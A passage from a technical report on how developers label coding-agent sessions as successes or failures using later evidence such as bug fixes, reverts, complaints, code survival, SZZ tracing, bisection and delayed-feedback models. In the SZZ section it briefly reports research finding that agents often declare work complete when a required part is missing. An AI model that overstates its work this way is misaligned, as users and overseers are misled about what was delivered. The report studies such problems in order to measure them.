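*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded when a later commit changed or removed each one. For corrective changes, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). This means that, among lines still untouched on a given day, an agent's line was 49% more likely than a comparable human line to receive a corrective change the next day. For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11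 (0.85 to 1.45), which is consistent with either a lower or a higher rate for agents. For reverts alone, it was 1.42, but the interval (0.57 to 3.54) is too wide to support a conclusion.

Corrective changes are uncommon in both groups, despite the 49% increase. Within 180 days of the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Follow-up fixes can therefore inform the labels of only a small part of the code.

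Rahman and colleagues question whether agent code needs more repair. In their data from 215 repositories, after correcting for the classifier's mistakes, the share of modifications that fixed a defect was nearly the same for Devin (24.4%), agents working under closer supervision (24.0%) and humans (23.6%). When they applied Xia and Miller's design to these data, the result for corrective changes depended on which classifier they used. However, Xia and Miller's rules had matched one author's labels on 100 commits with a kappa of 0.94, so crude keyword matching alone can't explain their result. The higher rate of fixes for agent code seems plausible but unsettled.

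It also matters who made the fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the verified fixes, and Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. In those cases, the evidence about the session comes partly from an agent, which decides what counts as a defect and writes the commit message, so it is less independent than a colleague's correction would be.

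### Bug reports and complaints

A bug report or complaint is a statement, made after the session, that the software does something wrong or fails to do something it should. It might appear in the project's issue tracker, a support ticket or a message to the sales team.

Complaints can reveal problems that tests and reviewers never look for, because customers use real data in ways nobody planned. But they describe the symptom as the customer sees it. "The totals are wrong" could mean that the agent got the calculation wrong, that the customer supplied bad data, or that the total is correct but excludes tax the customer expected it to include.

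The tax example is a false alarm if nobody had stated that requirement. The user asked for an export with totals, and the agent delivered one. A product manager might still call it a failure because it did not meet the customer's needs. Before using complaints, an agent's developer therefore has to decide whether W refers to the request as written or to the need behind it. If it refers to the need, training will penalize agents for failing to guess things missing from the session record, although it may also teach them to ask.

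People who file and sort reports also make mistakes. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Herzig and colleagues in which 33.8% of the bug reports in five projects were misclassified. A pipeline that relies only on the "bug" tag in an issue tracker would count all of these as bugs.

Complaints are likely to miss faults that leave the user no worse off than before. If an agent claims to have made a slow page faster and the page stays slow, the customer sees nothing new to complain about. Several of the ineffective performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* could go unreported for this reason. Other users find a workaround or stop using the feature without telling anyone. The studies of agent code described here use data from repositories rather than support desks, and they don't report how often agent sessions lead to complaints.

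### Code survival after the merge

Code survival after the merge is the share of a session's merged lines that nobody has changed or deleted by a given date. The 59.4% that Baumann and colleagues reported for SWE-chat is a different measure, which stops at the commit. A merged line has already got past the user and usually a reviewer, so whether it survives depends more on how the project develops.

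The earlier *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, at least five months for every line. With each pull request counted equally, later commits had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines, and the hazard ratio of 0.83 means agent lines were changed at a lower rate. When each line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant because a few enormous pull requests dominated. Xia and Miller found a higher rate for agent lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11, but that difference isn't significant either. Much of the disagreement among such studies comes from how they track and compare lines.

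The early figures are closer together. Within 14 days of the merge, developers had changed 8.3% of the lines from supervised agents (mainly Copilot and Codex), 12.0% of the lines from Devin and 9.6% of the lines from humans. Rahman and colleagues treat these changes as neutral, because people also edit code to add features or adapt it to a new environment. If only about one modification in four fixes a defect, labeling every modified line as bad will usually mean mistaking some other kind of change for a fix.

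Tracking later changes by file instead of by line can make the problem worse. Later commits touched 84.2% of the files that agents' pull requests had changed, three times the share for lines. If a label required the whole file to stay unchanged, almost every session would fail.

Survival also depends heavily on where the code is in the project. Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict whether anyone would later modify a file that an agent had worked on, and scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models that used the words in the code scored about 0.70. A simple model that used only the size of the file and the number of changes in the previous three months scored 0.78. An agent working in a busy part of the project will have more of its lines replaced, however good they are.

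The opposite error is to label bad code as good when it has lasted only because nobody uses it. An agent might add an export option that crashes every time, and if no customer selects it, all its lines will still be there a year later. Rahman and colleagues make the general point that code can go unmodified because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet.

### How far one event moves the label

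Each kind of event can follow both sound and unsound work, so its value as evidence depends on how much more often it follows one than the other. Bayes' rule uses that ratio to update the probability of W, the variable for whether the work is sound. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of sessions produce sound work, and that teams revert 10% of unsound work and 1% of sound work.

Out of 1,000 sessions, 800 are sound and 200 are not. Teams revert 8 of the sound ones and 20 of the unsound ones, or 28 altogether. The probability that a reverted session was sound is therefore

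P(W = 1 | revert) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2) = 0.008 / 0.028 ≈ 0.29.

A revert lowers the probability that the work was sound from 0.8 to 0.29. Reverts are ten times as common after unsound work as after sound work, but a rule that labels every reverted session a failure would still be wrong for more than a quarter of them. The rule would also miss most unsound work, because 180 of the 200 unsound sessions have no revert.

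Odds make it easier to add further evidence. They are the probability that the work is sound divided by the probability that it isn't, so the starting odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. A revert multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the revert rate for sound work divided by the revert rate for unsound work, or 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The new odds are 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is again a probability of 0.29.

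Small errors in detecting reverts can weaken this evidence considerably. Suppose the search also picks up reverts of other people's changes, adding two percentage points to the revert rates for both sound and unsound work. The ratio becomes 0.03/0.12, or 0.25, so a detected revert lowers the odds that the work is sound from 4:1 to only 1:1, a probability of 0.5. Weaker signals change the probability even less. If somebody edits 40% of unsound work and 30% of sound work within six months, an edit lowers the probability only from 0.8 to 0.75.

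The result also depends on how likely the work was to be sound before the revert is considered. If an agent's work is sound only half the time, the original revert would leave a 0.09 probability that the work was sound. This starting probability should also vary between sessions. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a repository, pull requests that took more rounds of work before merging were more likely to need a fix afterwards, so the same revert should probably count more against a session that took more rounds.

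The published revert rates can't replace the invented ones because they mix sound and unsound work. The reasons for reverts that Oukay and colleagues collected do allow a rough check of the example, in which 20 of 28 reverts (71%) concern unsound work. In their sample, the share would be about 22% if only malfunctioning code counts as unsound, and about 75% if side effects, overengineering, poor quality and dependency trouble also count. To get usable rates, a developer would need people to inspect a sample of sessions closely, decide which were sound, and then count the later events in each group.

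Suppose a complaint also arrives, and complaints follow 5% of unsound work and 1% of sound work, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If the complaint is independent of the revert, the odds that the work was sound fall from 0.4 to 0.08, and the probability falls from 0.29 to 0.07. The two events are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the work was sound, learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. This might hold roughly if the complaint came from a customer on an older release who didn't know about the revert, and the team had never heard from that customer.

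In the export session from the start of the report, the customer complained on day 12 and the team reverted the change on day 13, very likely in response, so the two events are probably not independent. Suppose that after a complaint, the team reverts 60% of unsound work, and also 30% of sound work because that is the quickest way to satisfy the customer. The complaint alone lowers the odds that the work is sound from 4 to 0.8, and the revert that follows only halves them, to 0.4. The probability that the work is sound is then 0.29, the same as after a revert alone. Treating the two events as independent would have given 0.07.

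Test results can produce the same illusion on a larger scale. One broken function or network outage may cause forty tests to fail overnight, and a program that multiplies forty likelihood ratios together will assign near-certainty to a conclusion that rests on that single cause. In the export case, the colleague who committed the fix on day 4 may have been reacting to the nightly failure on day 1. A safer method is to group events that probably share a cause into one incident, and to estimate how often incidents of that kind follow sound and unsound work.

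## Tracing a later event back to one session

A developer can use a revert or a complaint to correct a label only if they know which session it concerns. Attribution means deciding which session, if any, caused a later outcome. It usually involves tracing the event to the faulty lines, those lines to the commit that introduced them, and that commit to the segment in which the agent wrote it.

Suppose the customer's complaint on day 12 of the export example is about a wrong total. Somebody must first find the line that calculates the total. Git can then show the last commit that changed the line, and the agent's logs may show which segment produced that commit. Each step can go wrong. Several functions might contribute to the total, the last commit may only have re-indented the line, and the commit may mix the agent's work with the user's manual edits.

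### Linking commits to segments

Wang, Chen and colleagues built the part of the chain nearest the session for OpenHands. Their method has five steps.

1. Take a pull request and list its commits.
2. Search the output of the agent's tools for commit identifiers, the 40-character codes that Git gives to commits. An agent that browses a project's history prints many identifiers of other people's commits, so the method looks for signs that the agent created the commit, such as Git's confirmation message followed by counts of changed files.
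3. Match each identifier to the pull request's list, using either all 40 characters or a prefix of at least seven.
4. If the evidence is ambiguous, leave the segment without a survival label.
5. Compare the lines in the matched commits with the final merged change.

The score for a segment is its code survival at the merge:

survival = (lines from the segment's commits that are in the merged change) / (all lines those commits added or modified)

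Suppose one pull request contains the work of two segments. In segment A, the user asks for an export function, and the agent makes two commits of 90 and 30 lines. In segment B, the user asks for a different date format, and the agent makes one commit of 60 lines, which replaces 54 lines of A's first commit. Before the merge, the user deletes 12 lines of A's second commit and 3 of B's lines. This gives

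survival(A) = (36 + 18) / (90 + 30) = 0.45

survival(B) = 57 / 60 = 0.95

The labels then depend on the rule.

| Rule for calling a segment a success | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| The team merged the pull request | success | success |
| At least half of the lines survive at the merge | failure | success |
| Every line survives at the merge | failure | failure |

A's score could be low because its code was bad, or because the user changed their mind about the dates after seeing sound work. In the second case, the formula lowers A's score for a request that came later.

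The method favors precision and leaves most segments without a survival label, but some wrong links could still get through. One pattern it accepts is the message Git prints when it moves a branch forward to include newer commits. An agent that downloads a colleague's commits to the same pull request can trigger it too, so the segment might get credit for the colleague's work. The method also compares lines by file path, type of change and text, so if somebody renames a file before the merge, all its lines could seem to have disappeared.

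The larger limitation is that the measure ignores everything after the merge. If B's code mishandles some dates and a customer notices on day 12, B keeps its score of 0.95, even if someone reverts the code on day 13. The score is a useful measure of how much of the work got through review, but a label that reflects later bugs needs a chain that continues past the merge.

Merging often breaks that chain. Many teams squash a pull request, which combines its commits into one, or rebase it, which recreates them on top of the latest version of the project. The resulting commits normally have new identifiers that never appeared in the agent's tool output. Teams had squashed or rebased 2,575 of the 2,794 merged pull requests that Rahman and colleagues followed. A search from a later bug back to a squashed commit can identify the pull request, but it can't separate segment A from segment B unless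 the developer has kept the original commits.

SWE-chat starts from the agent's edits instead of its commits. Developers who contribute to it use Entire, an open-source tool that saves session transcripts on a separate branch of the repository, links them to commits, and records which committed lines came from the agent and which from a human. To measure how much of the agent's code survives to the commit, Baumann and colleagues also replay every tool call that changed a file. They tag each line as older than the agent's work or written by the agent, update the tags after each call, and compare the result with what the user committed.

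This approach can credit the agent with its lines even when the user makes the commit, in which case the agent's tool output may contain no identifier. It can also separate the agent's lines from the user's within one commit. But a session can span several commits, and several sessions can contribute to the same commit, so Baumann and colleagues could use fewer than half of the sessions for this analysis. The replay may also assign lines to the wrong author if the user and the agent change a file at the same time. The survival measure stops at the commit, so it covers an even shorter part of the code's history than the OpenHands measure. For relabeling, the approach is mainly useful as a starting point, because a developer who knows which lines the agent wrote can look for them in later fixes.

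### Tracing a fix back with SZZ

The usual way to trace a bug fix back to the commit that introduced the bug is an algorithm called SZZ, named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. SZZ finds the lines that the fix deleted or changed, then runs the command git blame on the version just before the fix to find the last commit that changed each of those lines. It treats those commits as the likely sources of the bug.

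Suppose the fix on day 4 of the export example replaces one faulty line. If the agent was the last to change that line, SZZ points to the agent's commit, and the methods above may then trace the commit to the segment. But if the developer who edited the file on day 2 had re-indented the line, SZZ points to that developer's commit, even though the agent made the mistake.

SZZ can't trace a bug of omission when the fix only adds code. If the export function never checks for customers without an address, the fix may only insert a check, so there is no old line to trace. A developer can look up the neighboring lines instead, but whoever wrote those may not have caused the mistake. This is a serious gap for coding agents because the most common kind of overstatement that Yang and colleagues found was an agent declaring work complete when a required part was missing. A fix that adds the missing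 part may leave the session's label unchanged.

Refactoring can cause errors both before a bug fix and during it. An earlier refactoring can hide the commit that introduced the bug, as with the re-indented line. A developer may also tidy up code while fixing a bug, and SZZ will then trace lines that were never faulty. According to earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite, refactorings accounted for 6.5% of the lines SZZ flagged as introducing a bug and 19.9% of the lines developers removed in bug fixes.

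Fixes can also contain changes unrelated to the bug, as up to 15% did in another cited study. If the day-4 commit fixes the total and also renames a column heading, SZZ may trace the bug to the session that wrote the heading as well as the one that wrote the total.

Some errors come from the tools. Git has different algorithms for comparing two versions of a file, and switching between them changed SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Git blame works on whole lines, so a small edit to a line hides who wrote the rest of it. Blaming by line found the commit that introduced a given piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases, while a version that works on tokens (individual names and symbols) found it in 94.5% to 99.2%.

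SZZ also needs a list of actual bug fixes. In one widely cited study, 36% of the commits that keyword rules had labeled as bug fixes did not fix bugs. These figures come from different projects and partly overlap, so they can't be combined into an overall error rate. They suggest that a developer should not relabel a session as a failure based on one SZZ result alone.

### Finding the change that broke a test

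When a failed CI run doesn't identify the faulty line, a developer can rerun the test on older versions of the code. If last night's run passed and tonight's failed, one of the changes in between probably caused the failure. Bisection finds that change by binary search. The developer runs the test on the version halfway between the two, keeps the half in which the result switches from pass to fail, and repeats. With 16 changes between the two nightly runs, four more test runs are enough.

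Bisection tests what the code does, so it won't wrongly identify a commit that only re-indented or moved lines. But it needs an earlier version that passes the test. If the agent never built part of what the user asked for, a new test of that part fails on every earlier version too. Bisection therefore can't trace this kind of omission, and neither can SZZ.

The search takes more runs when the failure is intermittent. Suppose the agent's change makes a test fail 30% of the time. A single run on a faulty version then has a 0.7 probability of passing, which would send the search in the wrong direction. Running the test nine times on each version reduces that risk to 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04 for each faulty version, but the search then takes up to 36 runs instead of four.

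Even with a perfectly reliable test, bisection can single out a change that was harmless by itself. Suppose one session renames a database field while another session, working from an older copy of the project, adds a report that uses the old name. Each change passes its own tests, but the two fail together. Bisection picks out whichever change the team merged second, so the merge order determines which session gets the bad label.

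### How much the result depends on the method

All these methods involve choices that reasonable people make differently. Rahman and colleagues measured how much such choices matter when researchers follow code after the merge. They took 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories and varied nine things:

- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
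- which edits count as modifications
- how to classify the reason for an edit
- whether to compare code across repositories or only within them
- how to calculate uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who changed it

Labels depend directly on how a line is tracked. A simple method checks the line's original position, so it can report a modification when someone only inserted a line above it or renamed the file. Identity tracking follows the line itself through moves and renames. One of the researchers read the later history of 299 lines to check both methods. When identity tracking reported a modification, it was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the position method. Across 276,314 lines, the two methods disagreed on about 38%. Identity tracking missed about 7% of the modified lines, often because the file contained an identical line elsewhere.

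The choice of unit affects the overall comparison. One pull request contains 41.7% of the study's lines from Devin, the most autonomous of the agents, and later commits changed only 4.8% of that pull request's lines. The hazard ratio for Devin's code against human code is 0.90 when every line counts once, 1.19 when every pull request counts once, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines counts once.

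Rahman and colleagues combined the choices into 88 analyses, 22 of which compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories. When they treated every line as independent, they found that developers modified Devin's code significantly sooner in 15 of those 22. They found this in only 3 when they clustered the standard errors by repository to account for lines in the same project tending to change together.

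Treating lines as independent makes the data look far more informative than they are. For the main line-by-line comparison, the standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is) was 0.008 assuming independence and 0.38 with clustering. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the roughly 466,000 lines in that comparison carried about as much information as 200 independent ones. The researchers also shuffled the agent and human labels at random among the pull requests. About 9% of these shuffles produced at least 15 "significant" results in the same direction when lines were treated as independent.

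This doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 repositories contained both, and comparisons within them could detect only a difference of about threefold or more. Not every result depends on the method. For agents working under closer supervision, 42 of 44 analyses found that their code was modified at a lower rate than human code, although many of the differences were not significant.

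A single event can also affect the labels of many sessions. If a team reformats its whole project, one commit may change lines from fifty sessions. A rule that treats modified lines as a sign of bad work would then label all fifty sessions as failures because of one style decision. These failures should count as one incident, like the forty failed tests with a single cause. Comparing each session with others in the same repository also helps, because some projects rewrite all their code more often than others.

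A developer can also compute each label with two reasonable attribution methods and check whether they agree. If a session's label changes from success to failure when only the line tracker changes, the evidence that the session failed is weak, even if its survival score looks precise.

### When several people or sessions share the blame

Sometimes a successful trace leads to more than one cause. In the export example, the agent's function might return amounts in cents, while the developer who edited the file on day 2 assumed dollars. Each piece of code could be reasonable alone, but together they would show the customer totals a hundred times too large.

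In Rahman and colleagues' study, 10% of the 5,303 commits that modified lines changed code from more than one of the three groups compared (supervised agents, Devin and humans). The researchers assigned each of these commits to the group whose lines it changed most, and found that other rules made little difference to the overall shares of modifications made by agents. The choice of rule matters more when labeling a single session, because it can determine whether that session is blamed at all. Even the authorship of a whole pull request can be unclear. The researchers audited 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset credited to agents, and classified 21.8% as a mixture of agent and human work and 6.2% as human work.

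The user may also share responsibility. If the user asked the agent to "export all customers", the agent had to guess whether that included closed accounts, although it could have asked. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in its SWE-chat sessions. A developer who excuses the agent whenever the request was vague therefore misses a chance to encourage it to ask more often.

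One option is to split the blame by line count. If a fix changes ten lines, six from one session, three from another and one from a colleague, the shares could be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This is easy to calculate, but the colleague's single line could be the entire bug. When a test can reproduce the problem, it is better to remove each change in turn and rerun the test. If the test passes whenever either of two changes is missing, the failure required both, and an equal split is easier to defend.

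Developers can also weight evidence by the strength of its link to a session. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that stores past fixes for agents to look up, and later learns from whether a lookup led to a verified solution. The system multiplies its learning update by a weight: 1 if an explicit identifier connects the solution to the lookup, 0.75 if the system infers the connection from a recent, compatible event, and 0 if there is no link. A developer who adapted this scheme to session labels could check a sample of inferred links by hand and set their weight to the share that were correct.

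The weight can also enter the probability L(t) directly. In the invented figures used earlier, work had a 0.8 probability of being sound, and a revert lowered this to 0.29. Let q be the probability that the revert really concerned this session's work. If a revert of somebody else's work says almost nothing about this session, then

L(t) ≈ q × 0.29 + (1 − q) × 0.8.

The probability that the work is sound is about 0.42 when q = 0.75 and about 0.67 when q = 0.25, so a poorly linked revert changes it only modestly.

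The last option is to withhold the label, as Wang, Chen and colleagues do with ambiguous commits. This suits filtered fine-tuning, where each session is either included or excluded and a wrong label has its full effect. However, later events are easier to trace to a session when one person and one agent work alone, so a training set built only from traceable sessions would contain little of the shared work in which many bugs arise.

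Before choosing among these options, a developer may be able to settle the question by comparing the program with and without the session's change, which works for complaints as well as failed tests. In the export example, the developer could run the customer's data through the versions from just before and just after the session. If the total is right before the session and wrong after it, the edits on days 2 and 4 can't have introduced the fault, and the complaint can count against the session. If both versions give the right total, something later caused the problem.

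## How long to wait before calling a session successful

Many sessions have not been followed by a revert, complaint or other bad event so far, and the developer has to decide how many days without one justify a success label. The observation window is how long the developer follows a session's code before making its label final.

### Why a quiet session may still fail

Suppose the export function had caused no visible trouble in its first week, and the developer stopped following it on day 7. They would label the session a success, and the complaint on day 12 would come too late to change the label. Statisticians call such a record right-censored, because follow-up ended before anyone could see the event. The record shows only that a bad event, if there is one, takes more than seven days to arrive.

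Ignoring censoring can reverse a comparison. In Xia and Miller's data, 75.8% of agent lines were still unchanged at the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But the agent lines were younger on average, so people had had less time to change them. Among lines of the same age in the same repository, the agents' advantage disappeared, and agent lines changed at a slightly higher rate, though the difference wasn't significant (hazard ratio 1.11). This comparison also accounted for file type, so age may not explain the whole reversal.

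### What a quiet period is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet period should raise confidence in the work. Let p be the probability that the work is sound before any follow-up, and let F(t) be the chance that unsound work has been exposed by day t. If sound work never triggers a bad event, it always stays quiet, while unsound work stays quiet with probability 1 − F(t). Therefore

P(W = 1 | quiet for t days) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − F(t))).

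Suppose, for example, that 80% of sessions produce sound work, that people eventually expose 60% of the unsound work, and that exposure takes 30 days on average. Suppose also that the delay is exponential, so work that will eventually be exposed has the same chance of exposure each day until it happens. The fraction of unsound work exposed by day t is then F(t) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/30)). The table covers 1,000 sessions, of which 200 are unsound.

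| Day | Unsound sessions exposed | Unsound sessions still quiet | Probability that a quiet session is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 25 | 175 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 76 | 124 | 0.87 |
| 90 | 114 | 86 | 0.90 |
| 180 | 120 | 80 | 0.91 |

The developer learns almost nothing from a week without reverts, test failures or bug reports. Waiting beyond day 90 also adds little, because nobody will ever find the problems in 80 of the 86 unsound sessions that remain. However long the developer waits, the probability that a session with no reported problems is sound never rises above 800/880, or about 0.91.

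Better detection, unlike a longer window, can raise that ceiling. If people eventually exposed 90% of unsound work instead of 60%, a session that had been quiet for 90 days would have a 0.97 probability of being sound. But if a developer tracks only reverts, at the rates in the earlier example, a session that is never reverted has a 0.81 probability of being sound, barely above the 0.80 it started with.

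Calendar days are a crude measure of follow-up because some code runs far more often than other code. A login function may run thousands of times in its first hour, while the finance team's month-end export runs only once in 30 days. Where a developer has usage records, counting runs or releases would give a better idea of how much use a session's code has had without a known problem.

### How long exposure takes in practice

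Data on how long reverts take are scarce. Kraishan's 90-day revert rates don't show when during that period the reverts happened.

Xia and Miller found that fixes to lines written by agents and by humans accumulated fastest in the first few weeks after the merge. The gap between the two groups also opened early and then stayed roughly constant. A month of follow-up may therefore be enough to notice that one agent's code needs more repair than another's, though it is too short to find all the faults in either.

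Among lines that were later changed, Rahman and colleagues found a median of 40.1 days between the merge and the first change of any kind. Their comparison of agent and human code also depended on the length of follow-up. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, so someone who stopped then would have concluded that agent and human lines change at the same rate. It fell to 0.85 from then until day 90, and to 0.65 afterwards.

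Defects can go unfixed for months. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source repositories, where the first introduced a defect and the second fixed it. The median gap between the two was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215. In one case, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognizes a virtual environment (a separate set of installed packages). The change passed review but didn't work with environments made by the package manager conda. Users had reported widespread breakage by day 23, and the fix followed on day 25.

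Most of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the problem. Patel and colleagues found that bugs in Django, a web framework, took a median of 5.3 days from report to fix, although 22% took more than a month. In 129 of their 212 cases, the bug caused a wrong result rather than a crash, and wrong results are easy to overlook.

The 88-day median comes from a benchmark, not a representative sample of agent code. Patel and colleagues excluded pairs in which the later pull request only reverted the earlier one, and kept only defects they could reproduce with tests. Like every study of exposure times, theirs also omits defects nobody has found. Such data can show how quickly F(t) rises toward its ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is. They also tend to make delays look too short, because a study that follows code for one year can't record a two-year delay.

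If the median time to exposure in the invented example were 88 days, the mean would be about 127 days instead of 30. A session that had been quiet for 90 days would then have a 0.85 probability of being sound, and the probability would take about 330 days to reach 0.90. Even these figures may be optimistic, since the actual mean of 158 days suggests a longer tail than the exponential curve has.

### The delayed-feedback model from advertising

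Chapelle developed an influential method for handling late labels in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), where purchases could follow an advertisement by up to a month. He fits two models together, one to predict whether a click will ever lead to a purchase and the other to predict how long the purchase will take.

Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the likelihood, the function that the fitting procedure maximizes. For click i, let cᵢ be the probability of an eventual purchase, and let λᵢ be the daily rate at which purchases arrive among clicks that will lead to one, so that the mean delay is 1/λᵢ days. Both depend on the features of the click, such as the advertising campaign. The likelihood multiplies one factor for every click:

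- cᵢ λᵢ e^(−λᵢdᵢ) if a purchase followed after dᵢ days
- 1 − cᵢ + cᵢ e^(−λᵢaᵢ) if the click is aᵢ days old and no purchase has followed yet

The factor for a click without a purchase allows for both the possibility that no purchase will ever come, which has probability 1 − cᵢ, and the possibility that one will come later. For a brand-new click, the factor equals 1 whatever cᵢ is, so the click doesn't affect the estimate. As the click ages, the factor shrinks toward 1 − cᵢ, which is what an ordinary "no" would contribute. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose a day after which a click without a purchase counts as a "no". *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that, after fitting, the developer keeps the purchase model and discards the delay model.

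The method needs plenty of completed cases. When Safari and colleagues tried it on data from the advertising company Criteo, it had trouble converging, especially in the first two weeks, when few purchases were known. It also took about 21 times as long to run as their simpler correction, which adjusts the rate observed so far for outcomes that haven't arrived yet. As a rough example, suppose 4.5% of two-week-old sessions have had a bad event, and 37% of all bad events arrive within two weeks. The eventual rate is then about 0.045/0.37, or 12%. A developer with only a few dozen confirmed failures would probably do better with this kind of correction than with the full model.

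To apply Chapelle's model to coding agents, a developer would replace the purchase with the first bad event. The probability c would then be the chance that a session is ever exposed, which in the invented example is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. But many combinations of quality and detection give the same 12%:

| Share of work that is unsound | Share of unsound work ever exposed | Probability that a session is sound if it stays quiet forever |
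|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.45 |

If the delays are the same, all three situations produce the same event log, so fitting a model to the log can't distinguish them. The model can correct for failures that haven't been logged yet, but to learn about failures that never will be, the developer needs people to inspect a sample of sessions with no logged failures.

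The timing is also less favorable for code than for online purchases. In the Criteo data described in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), 58.7% of purchases came on the first day. The version of Chapelle's model that Safari and colleagues describe assumes that almost no purchases happen after a fixed window, which was 30 days for their data, but defects can appear later than any fixed window. The model also assumes that the chance of a purchase stays the same over time, whereas an agent's failure rate may change with every update.

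The exponential curve is easier to replace. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) learns the shape of the delay from the data, and it predicted purchases better than the exponential version on a real advertising dataset. A flexible curve should suit code too, since many faults surface in bursts after a release or at the end of a month.

### Waiting periods in defect prediction

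Researchers who predict software defects use models that estimate, as a developer commits each change, whether it will introduce a defect. To train these models, they need to know which past changes were defective. They learn this only after a delay, which they call verification latency.

In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019) label a change defective as soon as someone finds a defect in it, and clean if nobody has found one after a fixed waiting period. If a defect turns up after that, they correct the label and train on the example again.

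One study set the waiting period at 90 days after examining ten open-source projects with histories between 2003 and early 2018. Defects took from 1 day to 4,210 days to come to light. The median delay for each project ranged from 15 to 416.5 days, and was close to or below 90 days in eight of the ten. Even in some of those eight, about half of the defective changes would initially be labeled "clean". In Spring-integration, the slowest project, only a quarter of the known defects had come to light by day 75.

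Cabral and colleagues accept these errors because a longer wait means training on older code. Projects change, so a predictor trained on old code can become misleading, a problem known as concept drift. They cite earlier research in which predictors lost a significant amount of accuracy after a year, and which recommended training on changes from the last 90 days. Their 90-day wait is therefore a compromise between wrong labels and old data, not a point by which most defects have surfaced. They did not report how results differ between shorter and longer waits.

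Labeling failures immediately but successes only after a 90-day wait means that every session in the training set from the last 90 days is a failure. A critic trained on this data might learn to treat anything peculiar to the newest version of the agent, such as a new tool or turn of phrase, as a sign of failure.

In one experiment, Cabral and colleagues compared a predictor that learned from defective changes as soon as someone found them with one that learned from them only at the end of the waiting period. The table gives averages over the ten projects.

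| Result | Defect labels used at once | Defect labels held until the end of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes recognized | 46.5% | 36.9% |
| Clean changes recognized | 70.3% | 84.8% |
| Combined score (out of 100) | 45.0 | 45.9 |

Using the labels immediately made the predictor more likely to classify a change as defective, but didn't improve its overall performance. Results varied widely between projects. Holding the labels back reduced the share of defects detected in Fabric8 from 59.0% to 0.1%, but raised it in Neutron from 22.2% to 70.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because both predictors assumed a fixed ratio of defective to clean changes, based on the first 500 training steps, and holding labels back altered that ratio. Two methods that kept updating the ratio had combined scores of 60.7 and 63.0, so tracking the changing mix of labels seems to have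 mattered more than how early the defect labels arrived.

The labeling rule can easily be applied to agent sessions, but the 90-day wait may not suit them. The delays were measured on code that people wrote years ago, and SZZ, which has the weaknesses described earlier, linked the fixes to the changes. Wrong labels also have different consequences for agents. A defect predictor only advises a reviewer, but an agent trained on a session wrongly labeled successful may repeat its mistake in other people's repositories. Correcting the label later doesn't by itself undo what the agent has learned.

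### What waiting costs

Drift is more severe for an agent's developer, because training changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model's way of choosing its next action, and data are off-policy when they come from a different model than the one being trained. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, the model could be updated up to 432 times between a session and the end of a 90-day window.

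Old sessions are a poor guide to what the current model should change. Suppose an update in March makes the agent more likely to skip a slow test suite. A pipeline that waits 90 days would still be training on December's sessions, in which the agent ran the tests, and wouldn't have the first labels from the faulty version until June. Until then, training might correct behavior that the agent no longer shows.

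In principle, a developer can correct for this by weighting each old session by the current model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's. This weight is the product of the same ratio for every token the agent wrote, so in long sessions it can become very large or very small. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. A few sessions would then dominate the training, and capping their weights would bring back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

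Old sessions affect filtered fine-tuning less, because sound work remains a good example whichever model produced it. They can still do harm if the current model has become better than the one it is learning to imitate. They also affect a critic, which learns from one generation of agents and then judges the next, much like a defect predictor whose project has changed since training. Cabral and Minku warn in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction* that late labels may worsen the problems of drift.

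### Fixed windows, provisional labels and maturity weights

The simplest policy is a fixed window: the developer waits the same number of days after every session, then assigns a final label. This is easy to explain and gives problems the same time to appear whether the session was good or bad. But a short window produces more false successes, while a long one leaves the developer with older data. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* notes that the ideal length is unclear even in advertising.

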